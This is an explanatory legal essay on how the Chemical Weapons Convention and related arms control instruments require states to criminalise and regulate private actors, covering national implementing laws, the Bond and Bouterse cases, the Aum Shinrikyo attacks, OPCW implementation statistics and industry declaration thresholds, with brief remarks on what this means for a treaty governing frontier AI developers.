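# Treaty duties on states to prohibit and regulate private actors: arms control precedents and AI developers

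## How a treaty between states comes to bind private persons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, places duties only on the states that have joined it, and companies cannot join. A member state that makes nerve agent therefore breaches the treaty, but a chemical company in that state that makes the same agent does not. The company has acted illegally only if domestic law forbids the manufacture of nerve agent.

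Governments negotiate and sign arms control treaties, and the duties generally fall on governments. That is nearly enough for intercontinental missiles, since hardly anyone else could build one, but not for chemical weapons, which a private group can make. Japanese extremists carried out two attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995, as Chief Justice Roberts recalled in 2014 in the US Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States*. Treaty drafters have therefore also required states to pass laws that apply to the persons and companies on their territory. A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need a similar requirement, because private companies, usually known as frontier AI developers, train most of the most capable general-purpose models.

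### From treaty to penalty

A treaty duty reaches private persons through a series of domestic steps, usually called national implementation. The state first passes implementing legislation, which makes the treaty's duties binding on persons and companies. That legislation puts an agency in charge of the scheme and empowers it to demand information and enter premises. Firms register with the agency, apply for licences and file reports, and seldom deal with the treaty itself. Anyone who makes a banned substance or conceals a plant faces a fine or prison, provided that investigators find out and prosecutors act. If one step is missing, the treaty still binds the state but may have no effect on the person it was meant to restrain.

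The Dutch act on chemical weapons is a good example because the government explained each step in a 1994 memorandum to the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting*. The Netherlands had no chemical weapons to destroy, so the treaty's articles on destruction required no domestic measures. It did need measures for the reports that industry would have to file and for the duty to make certain conduct a crime. In the treaty, "each State Party" undertakes never to develop or produce chemical weapons, while Article 2 of the Dutch bill, as published on the government site Officiële Bekendmakingen, opens with words that mean "it is forbidden to" and so applies to everyone.

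Under the bill, firms had to notify the government if they produced, processed or consumed the chemicals on the treaty's lists. The government expected 5 to 10 producers and about 150 traders to fall under the main notification duty. Many more firms would have to report bulk production of certain organic chemicals, and the memorandum listed processors of oils, fats, starch and milk among the affected industries. The minister of economic affairs would appoint supervising officials from customs and the ministry's own Economic Control Service. International inspectors received a right of entry, which in some cases extended to private homes.

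The government addressed penalties and staffing last. In its reply to members of parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (1995), it confirmed that a breach of the bans would fall in the highest category of the Economic Offences Act. It also acknowledged that the Economic Control Service did not have enough people for the extra work, and pointed to an increase in the ministry's budget. Without inspectors, the statute would have formally met part of the treaty's requirements but changed little in chemical plants.

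Other states have adopted similar schemes, with local variations. According to the text on Indian Kanoon, India's bill set up a National Authority, the office that each party to the Convention must designate to run implementation, and required people in relevant lines of work to register. Hong Kong's bill, according to a Legislative Council brief, banned chemical weapons, extended the ban to acts abroad by Chinese nationals who are permanent residents, and required anyone who finds a suspected chemical weapon to notify the authorities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, gives legislators a checklist that requires national law to make persons and companies report to the National Authority. Without that obligation, the government would have no reliable data to pass on.

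### Direct effect, and why crimes need a statute anyway

Countries differ on whether a ratified treaty automatically becomes domestic law. In the United States, some treaties do, but many need legislation first. The Supreme Court in *Bond* treated the Chemical Weapons Convention as "not self-executing". The convention created obligations only for states, and American courts could not enforce it until Congress legislated. Congress did so in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which makes it a federal crime for a person to use or possess a chemical weapon.

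The case shows that the statute, rather than the treaty, then determines what private persons may do. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, went at least 24 times to the home of her husband's lover and spread toxic chemicals on the woman's car door, mailbox and door knob. The victim suffered one minor burn on the thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 Act, but the US Supreme Court held that the Act did not reach a purely local assault like this one. The Court doubted that the treaty covered such conduct but did not decide the point. It needed only to interpret the statute, and it did so in light of the division of power between the federal government and the states, which has no bearing on the treaty. Two people who do the same thing in different countries may therefore face different rules, even if both countries are parties to the same treaty.

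In the Netherlands, by contrast, a treaty can bind private persons without Parliament re-enacting it, which lawyers call direct effect. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the constitution (ICL, *Netherlands Constitution*, 2008), treaty provisions whose contents can bind all persons do so once the government has published them, and they override conflicting statutes.

Yet the Dutch parliament passed an act to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, as it had done for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1981 (*Uitvoeringswet verdrag biologische wapens*, Staatsblad 1981). The treaties are part of the reason. A clause under which each state "shall" enact penal legislation is an instruction to the legislature, and a judge cannot convict anyone of failing to follow it. The Dutch constitution is the other part. Article 16 rules out punishment for an act that was not an offence under the law at the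 time, Article 107 leaves criminal law to Acts of Parliament, and Article 89 requires an Act to fix the penalties attached to government regulations. If a treaty banned nerve agent but set no penalty, a court would have no sentence to impose. The constitution also requires legislation outside criminal law. Article 12 allows officials to enter a home against the occupant's will only where statute provides for it, so the Dutch government needed legislation before it could give international inspectors the access it had promised.

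In 2001 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands applied the requirement of prior law when it refused to allow the prosecution of Desiré Bouterse, the former military ruler of Suriname, over the torture and killing of 15 opponents in December 1982. The International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor-General of the Supreme Court v. Desiré Bouterse* explains that the Torture Convention entered into force in 1987 and the Dutch implementing act in 1989, and that applying the convention to earlier acts would have violated Article 16. The case also lacked any link to the Netherlands. Because the killings came before the convention, the judgment does not settle whether a treaty alone could support a conviction for acts committed after it entered into force.

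American law reaches a similar result in a different way. Dodge (2013), in *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States*, gave the general rule that even a self-executing treaty cannot create a federal crime. In *Henfield's Case*, in 1793, the government prosecuted a man for violating treaties, though no statute made his conduct a crime. The prosecution failed, and Congress passed the Neutrality Act the next year. Dodge, a law professor who had co-written a brief in *Bond* defending the 1998 Act, read two later Supreme Court decisions, from 1812 and 1816, as ruling out such prosecutions. Another lawyer, Marty Lederman, replied beneath the article that neither decision established any such limit and that the question remains open. Even on Dodge's view, the statute can be short. In 1820 the Court upheld one that punished piracy "as defined by the law of nations".

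Dodge noted that some countries give treaties direct effect even in criminal law, and have done so for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is safer to say that most states need a statute before they can punish anyone, and that a treaty requiring them to pass one will work whether or not they give treaties direct effect.

### What the treaties ask states to do

One duty is that the state itself must not do what the treaty forbids or help others do it. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to engage in prohibited activity. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* likewise begins by forbidding states to support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A ministry that supplies precursors to a militia breaches this duty directly, but a government can comply by refraining from such acts, without passing any law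 on private conduct.

A state may also have to prohibit others from committing the act and punish those who do. States do this through criminal law. The Convention's penal clause, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers "natural and legal persons", meaning people and bodies such as companies. States have some freedom in how they fit the prohibition into their existing codes. The Dutch government, for instance, did not create a separate offence of assisting a chemical weapons programme, because the ordinary law on complicity and incitement already covered it.

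Supervising lawful activity is a separate task, made necessary by how the Convention defines a chemical weapon. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The same chemical may therefore be legal in one warehouse and a weapon in another. Banning all toxic chemicals would close much of the chemical industry, while a criminal statute alone would leave the police to discover misuse after it happened. *National Implementation Measures*, by VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states draft such laws, explains that governments must therefore also regulate and oversee activities that involve these chemicals. Dutch hospitals, for example, used small amounts of a nitrogen mustard, an agent on the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals, as a medicine. The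 bill's ban did not cover hospital use below 100 grams a year, but suppliers had to apply for an exemption.

A treaty on frontier AI would face the problem of defining what to prohibit, because a model that can help design a drug may also help design a toxin. A simple prohibition would fit less well, since nobody proposes to treat every developer as a criminal.

### Results and efforts

Some duties require a state to achieve a result, and others, which international lawyers usually call obligations of conduct, require it to make an effort. A state that fails to achieve a required result is in breach however hard it tried, but it breaches an obligation of conduct only if it did less than it reasonably could.

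The duty to enact a criminal statute is a duty of result, so a state without the statute is in breach even if nobody on its territory has ever made sarin. A state that has the statute and enforces it competently does not breach the duty to legislate if a chemist evades the police. Whether the state did enough to stop the chemist is a matter of due diligence, the standard of reasonable effort to prevent harm by others.

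Treaty texts rarely label their duties in this way, and one sentence may contain both kinds. Resolution 1540 obliges states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws". Anyone can check the statute book to see whether a state has adopted a law, but enforcement goes on for years, and deciding whether a law is "appropriate" or "effective" takes judgment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to take the necessary measures to ensure that toxic chemicals serve only peaceful purposes. This duty is harder to classify, because "ensure" suggests a result and "measures" suggests an effort. The more plausible reading is that a state must have controls capable of achieving this purpose but need not guarantee that nobody will ever evade them, though the wording alone does not require that reading.

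Even where a treaty fixes the result, states are mostly free to choose how to implement it. The Convention leaves each party to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". In *Bond* the Court quoted the lawyer Lisa Tabassi, who found it unsurprising that the treaty is "so vague" on national implementation, since states reserve the making and enforcing of law to themselves. This flexibility made it easier for states with very different legal systems to join, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell good implementation from a statute that isn't enforced.

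### Who counts as a non-state actor

In much writing on security, a non-state actor is a terrorist group, a militia or a smuggling ring. Taken literally, the phrase covers anybody other than a state, including a university or a listed company. Resolution 1540 has encouraged both usages. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, recalled that states conceived the resolution as a measure against terrorists who might acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, although its text does not rely on a definition of "terrorist". The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities concerned. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* confirms that the concept is deliberately broader than terrorism. The thesaurus entry in the UN Digital Library's *Non-State Actors*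 uses the resolution's definition and cross-references corporations and the private sector as well as guerrillas and mercenaries.

A company can operate legally and still not act under the "lawful authority" of a state when it pursues its own business. A contractor that builds something on a government's orders probably does act under that authority. A firm that works for itself under a government licence is a harder case, which the definition does not resolve.

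A clause aimed only at illicit groups would affect AI developers only as places from which a criminal might steal a model, if at all. If the clause covered any private body, it would include developers, and its drafters would have to decide what a lawful developer may still do, and under what licence or reporting duty. A developer that trains a model under a defence contract may fall outside the definition because it acts for the state, in which case the state's duties regarding its own conduct would apply.

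### The instruments

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) pointed out that Resolution 1540, by contrast, binds every UN member because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. The dates below are those of adoption or opening for signature.

| Instrument | Date | Addressee | Main duties |
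|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | States parties | Abstain; prohibit and prevent |
| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | 1980, amended 2005 | States parties | Protect materials; punish offences |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | States parties | Abstain; prohibit and punish; supervise industry |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | All UN member states | Give no support; prohibit; control materials |
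| International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism | 2005 | States parties | Punish offences |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | Parties to the convention | Govern public-sector AI; address private-sector risks by a means each party chooses |
| Draft AI treaties | Proposals only | States that would join | License, declare and restrict frontier AI |

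## The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to make private chemical weapons work a crime

Article VII extends the Chemical Weapons Convention's bans to private persons. It requires each party to adopt the measures needed to implement the treaty. In particular, each party must ban the prohibited activities domestically and back the ban with criminal law, not permit those activities in any place under its control, and apply its criminal law to its nationals abroad. Later paragraphs cover cooperation between governments, the National Authority and reports to the OPCW.

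### Article VII clause by clause

Paragraph 1(a), as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a party to prohibit natural and legal persons "anywhere on its territory", or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the Convention forbids a state to do. The clause does not list offences, so a legislator must derive them from Article I, which is reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*. Under that article, states undertake never to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Some of Article I is hard to apply to private actors. For example, it also bans "military preparations" to use chemical weapons, and a legislator has to decide what that means for a company or a sect.

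The ban required by paragraph 1(a) must cover foreigners as well as citizens. Because the clause calls for penal legislation, a party cannot comply through a licensing rule whose only sanction is loss of the licence. The position of companies is less clear. The ban must cover legal persons, but some legal systems hold only the people who run a company criminally liable, not the company itself. The wording allows a state with such a system to argue that it complies if it forbids the conduct to companies and punishes their managers.

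Paragraph 1(b) requires a party not to permit prohibited activity "in any place under its control". It mentions neither persons nor criminal law. A state that occupies foreign land, or runs a base there, may control the place without having full power to legislate for it, and must then stop the activity by other means. "Permit" suggests that the state knows of the activity or tolerates it, so a state probably does not breach this clause by failing to stop a hidden laboratory that nobody could reasonably have found.

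Paragraph 1(c) requires each party to extend its penal legislation to prohibited acts that its nationals commit anywhere in the world. This duty covers only natural persons. If a company registered in one country builds a nerve agent plant in another, the home state must be able to prosecute any of its own citizens who worked there, but paragraph 1(c) does not oblige it to prosecute the company. That is left to the state where the plant stands, which may be outside the Convention or may never have passed a law to implement it. Governments may go further than the clause requires, within the limits that international law sets on jurisdiction. But if an AI treaty copied the clause as it stands, a developer could move a forbidden training run to a foreign subsidiary, and its home state would have no duty to punish the firm.

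Under paragraph 2, parties must cooperate and give each other the appropriate form of legal assistance, such as evidence or witness statements for a prosecution. The nuclear security conventions oblige a state that finds a foreign suspect on its territory to either try or extradite that person, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not. Under paragraph 3, parties must give the highest priority to people's safety and the protection of the environment while they carry out the Convention.

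The next two paragraphs of Article VII require each party to designate or establish a National Authority and to inform the OPCW of the legislative and administrative measures it has taken. By 31 July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), Somalia was the only one of the 193 parties without a National Authority. Some 184 parties had reported on their measures at least once, and 159 had submitted the text of some or all of them. The article closes with duties to protect confidential information and to cooperate with the OPCW.

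### Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese statutes

The sarin attacks in Japan came after governments had agreed on this text but before it entered into force. Aum Shinrikyo, a religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, had recruited chemists, bought precursors through front companies and built a sarin plant at its compound near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 members released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto, and eight people eventually died. On 20 March 1995 members punctured bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

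No government had ordered or supported any of this. Japan had signed the Convention in January 1993 but had not yet ratified it or implemented it in law, and making sarin was not in itself an offence. Investigators had found sarin residue near the compound in late 1994, months before the subway attack. Prosecutors could charge murder after people had died, or preparation for murder before then, but the second charge required proof of an intention to kill. Where making sarin is a crime, prosecutors need to prove little more than what the plant produced.

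It is uncertain whether a statute would have prevented the subway attack. The police already had grounds to suspect the group of kidnapping and murder but had been slow to act against a registered religious body. A ban on manufacture would have given them a simpler basis for a search, though they might not have used it.

Japan enacted two statutes within about a month of the subway attack. The Act on the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the Regulation of Specific Chemicals implemented the Convention, which Japan ratified in September 1995. Parliament passed that act so soon after the attack that officials must have drafted most of it beforehand. The other, a short act on bodily harm caused by sarin and similar substances, was a direct response to the attack. It made possessing or producing sarin punishable by up to seven years in prison, and releasing it so as to endanger the public punishable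 by up to life. Neither act could apply to what Aum had already done, and the courts convicted its members of murder and other existing crimes.

Australian police later found traces of sarin abroad too, at a remote sheep station in Western Australia that Aum had bought in 1993 and where members had apparently tested the agent on sheep. Paragraph 1(c) covers this kind of case, in which the suspects may have returned to their own country before anyone finds the laboratory.

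### What happens when a statute copies the treaty

The simplest way for a legislature to comply with paragraph 1(a) is to repeat the treaty's words in its criminal code, as the US Congress did in the 1998 Act at issue in *Bond v. United States*. The Act adopts the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon, including the exception for permitted purposes, and defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes.

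The definition's breadth does little harm in a treaty between governments, which seldom keep household irritants for hostile ends, but in a criminal code it covers many minor malicious acts. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a parent who, tired of asking the children to clean the goldfish tank, considers killing the fish with a few drops of vinegar. On a literal reading, that parent possesses a chemical weapon, as did Carol Anne Bond, who had taken an arsenic compound from her employer and bought potassium dichromate online for her attacks.

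Six justices avoided this result because they required a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes and found none. Justice Scalia, writing separately, thought the text plainly covered Bond and would have held that Congress had no power to punish her under it. He also objected that people would now have to weigh all the circumstances to learn whether their conduct was a felony. That is a serious objection to a criminal statute, and the majority did not draw a precise line in reply. The ruling probably did little practical damage, because most earlier prosecutions under the Act had involved terrorist plots or substances that could have harmed many people, and the judgment did not affect such cases.

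A legislator could exclude trivial cases by setting a minimum quantity, using a closed list of chemicals or requiring intent to cause mass harm. But each of these limits would leave some conduct that the Convention forbids lawful under national law, putting the state in breach of paragraph 1(a). Copying the treaty's definitions into national law avoids that breach, but leaves prosecutors and judges to decide which cases are too trivial to pursue. The OPCW's criteria require national law to contain these definitions.

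### The seven initial measures

In 2013 the parties agreed on new criteria for judging national laws after concluding that the old ones were obsolete and ineffective. The core criteria are seven initial measures, the minimum for a party that has neither chemical weapons nor a declarable chemical plant. The table lists these measures and the number of parties that had reported each in full by 31 July 2025, according to the OPCW.

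| Initial measure | What national law must do | Parties reporting it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Define chemical weapons, toxic chemicals, precursors and permitted purposes | 139 to 148, depending on the term |
| Control regime | Control scheduled and toxic chemicals and have imports and exports reported | 133 to 136, depending on the schedule |
| Prohibitions | Forbid to persons and companies what Article I forbids to states | 153 |
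| Penalties | Attach criminal sanctions to those prohibitions | 150 |
| Extraterritorial application | Apply the criminal law to nationals abroad | 132 |
| Legal basis for regulations | Empower ministries to issue detailed rules | 142 |
| National Authority | Establish the office that runs implementation | 192 |

Parties with declarable plants also need additional measures on declarations, licences and inspectors' access.

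Of the 193 parties, 153 report a full ban on chemical weapons, but only 130 report all seven measures in full. Some of the other 63 could therefore prosecute someone who made sarin on their territory but not a citizen who made it abroad, or do not collect full trade data. The number of parties whose laws cover nationals abroad rose only from 122 in 2013 to 132, while the number with a full definition of toxic chemicals rose from 94 to 143. The definition of permitted purposes, which the line between an industrial chemical and a weapon depends on, has been adopted in full by the fewest parties.

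Definitions also cause problems for technical reasons. Some states put all their offences in a single penal code that has no place for definitions of treaty terms. Others have a general clause that gives treaty terms the same meaning in domestic law. Where a state has neither the definitions nor such a clause, the OPCW's staff ask how its courts would read the terms and then judge whether the measure is in place.

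A national law can also become outdated when the Convention changes. In November 2019 the parties added several groups of nerve agents, including the Novichok family, to Schedule 1, the Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals. The change took effect for every party on 7 June 2020. Five years later, 82 parties had carried it into national law or had needed no amendment, 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had either not acted or not informed the OPCW. Kiribati's 2006 act, as published on the legal database PacLII, provides for such changes by defining the Convention to include any later amendments that bind the country. A state that copies the list of chemicals into its own statute needs parliament to amend the statute each time the list changes. Delay affects the rules on licences and reports more than the ban on weapons, because the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon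 covers any nerve agent intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list.

### How many parties have legislated

By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported some implementing legislation, up from 142 in 2013. Of these, 130 had laws that covered all the initial measures, up from 107, and 36 had laws that covered only some. The other 27 parties had reported no legislation, down from 47. The parties supply this information themselves, and the OPCW's staff query entries that are inconsistent with earlier ones.

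In a later note to the Executive Council, the OPCW (2026) counted 131 parties with all the initial measures, 36 with some and 26 with none reported. The difference from the July 2025 count is probably due to the Marshall Islands, which had no legislation in that count but adopted its law that September. In *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a statement on behalf of two non-governmental organisations, Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the number of complete laws had risen by only two in the year to July 2025. That is close to the yearly average since 2013, and at that rate the remaining 62 parties will need more than 30 years to complete their laws.

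The shortfall varies by region. All 23 parties in Eastern Europe reported complete laws, as did 26 of the 29 in the group of Western European and other states. One or more initial measures were missing in 27 of 52 parties in Africa, 18 of 56 in Asia, and 15 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Many of the 27 parties worldwide with no reported law are small island states or poor countries with little chemical industry, but the 27 also include Kenya and Tanzania, as well as Libya and Syria, whose governments once ran chemical weapons programmes. A clandestine laboratory or a broker can still operate in a country without a chemical industry.

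Of the 27 parties with no reported law, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft. Some drafts have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia reported that they had abandoned theirs and would start again. The OPCW attributes the delays to more pressing priorities, elections that bring in ministers unfamiliar with the subject, poor coordination between ministries, staff turnover and too few people who can draft such a law. These reasons are believable, though they come largely from the governments concerned. In March 2025 the OPCW asked every party for an update and received 136 answers, but only 9 came from the 27 parties with no reported law.

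### The 2003 action plan and the 2017 decision

The parties had already tried setting a deadline in 2003. By that year, six years after the Convention entered into force, about 60% of them had reported on their measures and about a third claimed laws in all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025), an unsigned online essay. That October the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, adopted the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), which gave parties until the Conference's November 2005 session to put their laws in place. Article VII itself sets no date for legislation, so the plan made it clear when a party was late. It also asked parties for the full text of their laws.

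Negotiators argued over what would happen to states that missed the deadline. According to a US diplomatic cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, India and Iran threatened to block the plan. American and Spanish diplomats met both delegations and settled on wording that called it "imperative" for parties to meet the deadline and said that in 2005 the Conference would "consider and decide upon appropriate measures, if necessary". The cable gives only the US delegation's account. The compromise it describes left the consequences to a later meeting, where India and Iran could object again.

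When the deadline came, the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action* (2005), which reaffirmed the duty to legislate and continued the effort. In 2009 the Conference asked for annual reports on each party's progress, which the OPCW still produces. The plan probably sped up legislation. The share of parties with complete laws rose from about a third in 2003 to more than half in 2013, although the criteria changed in between. But eight years after the deadline, 47 parties had still not reported any law.

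By 2017 terrorist use of chemical weapons had become a more pressing concern. The extremist group Islamic State had used them in Syria, as OPCW investigators later confirmed. On 13 October 2017 the Executive Council, the smaller body that supervises the OPCW between Conferences, adopted a decision on chemical weapons use by non-state actors, meaning mainly terrorists. According to the OPCW's summary, the Council stressed the need for national laws that criminalise what the Convention prohibits, and recalled the separate duty under Article VI to control toxic chemicals. It also asked OPCW staff to help parties investigate and prosecute offenders and to report every year.

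The decision did not add a treaty duty, which would have required an amendment to the Convention. In practice, it has led to more training, legal advice and meetings. Some parties want to go further. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative to the OPCW, argued for a separate binding instrument on chemical terrorism and described counter-terrorism as outside the OPCW's duties, according to 360.ru's *Россия призвала создать конвенцию против химического и биологического терроризма*. The Council has taken a different view since 2001, when it said that fully implementing the Convention contributes to counter-terrorism. A new treaty would still need the same parliaments to write its offences into national law.

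### What the OPCW can do about a party that never legislates

Most of the OPCW's work on Article VII consists of help and reminders. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, review draft laws on request and run regional conferences for states with incomplete legislation. They also bring politicians to the headquarters in The Hague. In July 2025 a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, spent three days there and presented a timetable for its bill, which passed two months later. The programme selects states that are already close to adoption, so this case is weak evidence of what a visit would do for a government with no draft.

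The Secretariat cannot legislate for a party or compel its parliament to vote. It also cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, even into the alleged use of chemical weapons, as the Director-General reminded governments in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Pressure has to come from the other parties. A diplomat known as the facilitator leads the Executive Council's consultations on Article VII, and the agenda for the Council's July 2025 session (OPCW, 2025) included briefings from the facilitator and the Secretariat.

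Article XII of the Convention provides for penalties. The Council can ask a party to correct a compliance problem by a set date. If the party fails to do so, the Conference can, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend its rights under the Convention. In particularly grave cases, the Conference can refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. A party that never enacts a criminal statute breaches Article VII, so nothing in the text rules out using this procedure against it.

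In April 2021, the Conference suspended Syria's voting and other rights because Syria had possessed and used chemical weapons. SNHR, a Syrian human rights organisation, reports that Syria regained its rights in July 2026, although it had not fully met the conditions set in 2021. Syria was also among the 27 parties with no reported implementing law in July 2025, but this played no part in the suspension. Suspending a small state that has only failed to pass a bill would be hard to justify politically and might not work. The state may not care much about losing its vote, and the other parties would be punishing a government whose legal drafters they are trying to train.

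## How the Chemical Weapons Convention supervises lawful industry

Most companies that handle toxic chemicals make solvents, pesticides, plastics or medicines, not weapons. Article VI of the Convention confirms that states may develop, produce, trade and use such chemicals for any purpose the treaty does not prohibit. In return, each party must take measures to restrict the chemicals to those purposes and must open part of its industry to international checks.

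The second paragraph of Article VI, in the text published by the OPCW, contains both duties. The duty to ensure peaceful use covers every toxic chemical and precursor, while declarations and inspections cover only the chemicals on three lists, known as schedules, and the larger plants in the rest of the industry. International inspectors do not routinely visit plants outside these categories, so the national government is responsible for noticing misuse there.

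### The schedules and their thresholds

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have been used as weapons or pose a similarly high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes sarin, VX, the mustard agents and ricin, along with a few precursors. A party may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, such as testing gas masks. It must carry out most production at a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres.

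Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, a mustard gas precursor that manufacturers also use in inks and dyes. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

The fourth class, which the Convention calls "other chemical production facilities", consists of plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on any of the lists. These plants matter because an owner could switch their equipment from a harmless product to a dangerous one, as the UK government (2016) explained in its guidance on inspections. The rules are tighter for plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that also occur in nerve and mustard agents.

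The thresholds are in the treaty's Verification Annex, which sets out declarations and inspections in detail. On the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Verification Annex Part VII* gives the thresholds for Schedule 2, *Verification Annex Part VIII* covers Schedule 3, and *Verification Annex Part IX* covers the other plants.

| Class of chemical | Site declared if its yearly amount exceeds | Routine inspection possible if it exceeds |
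|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except under 100 g in a research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratory | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |
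| Unlisted organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes across the site | 200 tonnes across the site |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to sites that produce, process or consume a chemical, but the thresholds for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals apply only to production. A factory that buys and uses 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must therefore be declared, while one that buys and uses 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 precursor need not be. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt from the rules on unlisted chemicals, an exemption that covers much of the oil industry.

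### From the plant to the inspectors

A company first compares its output with the thresholds and reports to its National Authority. For example, the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) instructs every site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year to file a form in advance. The National Authority compiles the forms into a national declaration and sends it to the OPCW. Declarations on the past year are due within 90 days after it ends. Those on the coming year are due at least 60 days before it begins, or 90 days for Schedule 1 chemicals.

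The declaration names each site above the thresholds, with its owner and address. It also gives national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical and breaks down imports and exports by country, so the OPCW can compare one state's reported exports with another's reported imports. The Secretariat updates the parties on the filing of declarations, most recently in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

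The Secretariat then chooses sites to inspect. For Schedule 2 sites, it considers the toxicity of the chemicals, the quantities stored and how easily the plant could be converted to make weapons. It selects Schedule 3 sites and other plants at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. It notifies the government 48 hours before the team arrives at a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours before it arrives at any other site. An inspection may last up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours elsewhere, unless the team and the government agree to extend it.

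At all these sites, inspectors look for Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there. India's National Authority for the CWC describes the aim as ensuring that nobody produces warfare agents "in the guise of" peaceful manufacturing. At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors also check that quantities match the declaration and that nobody has diverted the chemical. The company must give them appropriate access to records. At Schedule 3 and other plants, inspectors see records only if the inspected state agrees that this would help.

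Under these rules, no site can receive more than two routine inspections a year. Schedule 3 sites and other plants also share a national cap of three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of such sites the country has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches that maximum with 340 sites, so a country with 3,000 has the same limit. The cap spreads the burden among states, but it also makes a plant in a country with a very large chemical industry less likely to be inspected.

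Routine inspections go only to declared sites. If a company hides a plant from its own government, the government cannot declare it and the OPCW has no reason to visit. Any party may request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, but none did in the Convention's first 25 years. In practice, the OPCW checks the accuracy of states' declarations, and states have to find the companies that fail to report.

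### A firm that makes four tonnes a year

Suppose a small company plans to make 4 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2027. It will sell 3 tonnes to an ink manufacturer at home and export the rest to a dye works in another member state. Thiodiglycol is a Schedule 2 precursor, and 4 tonnes is above the 1-tonne threshold for declaration but below the 10-tonne threshold for inspection.

The government must declare the planned production by 2 November 2026, 60 days before the year begins, and will want the company's form some weeks earlier. The declaration includes the site, its owner, the building that houses the plant, whether the plant makes only thiodiglycol or other products too, and how much it could make at full capacity. It also includes the planned tonnage, the months of production and the purpose. If a customer then orders an unplanned batch, the government must declare it at least five days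 before production starts.

By 30 March 2028 the government must file again, this time with the amounts that the company actually produced and exported in 2027. The declaration lists the sale to the ink manufacturer as a domestic sale to industry, if possible with the type of final product, and names the destination country for the export. The ink manufacturer would need its own declaration because it consumes more than 1 tonne. The dye works, which uses exactly 1 tonne in this example, would also need one if it used slightly more. If the company stopped producing thiodiglycol at the end of 2027, its site would still be declarable for three more years, because the rule also covers activity in the three previous calendar years.

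At 4 tonnes, the site faces no routine inspection for its thiodiglycol, but it could still receive one for another reason, such as making more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals. If its thiodiglycol output rose to 12 tonnes, the OPCW would have to carry out a first inspection within a year of the declaration. The inspectors would assess the risk, which affects how often they return. The government and the OPCW would normally set out the detailed procedures in a written agreement.

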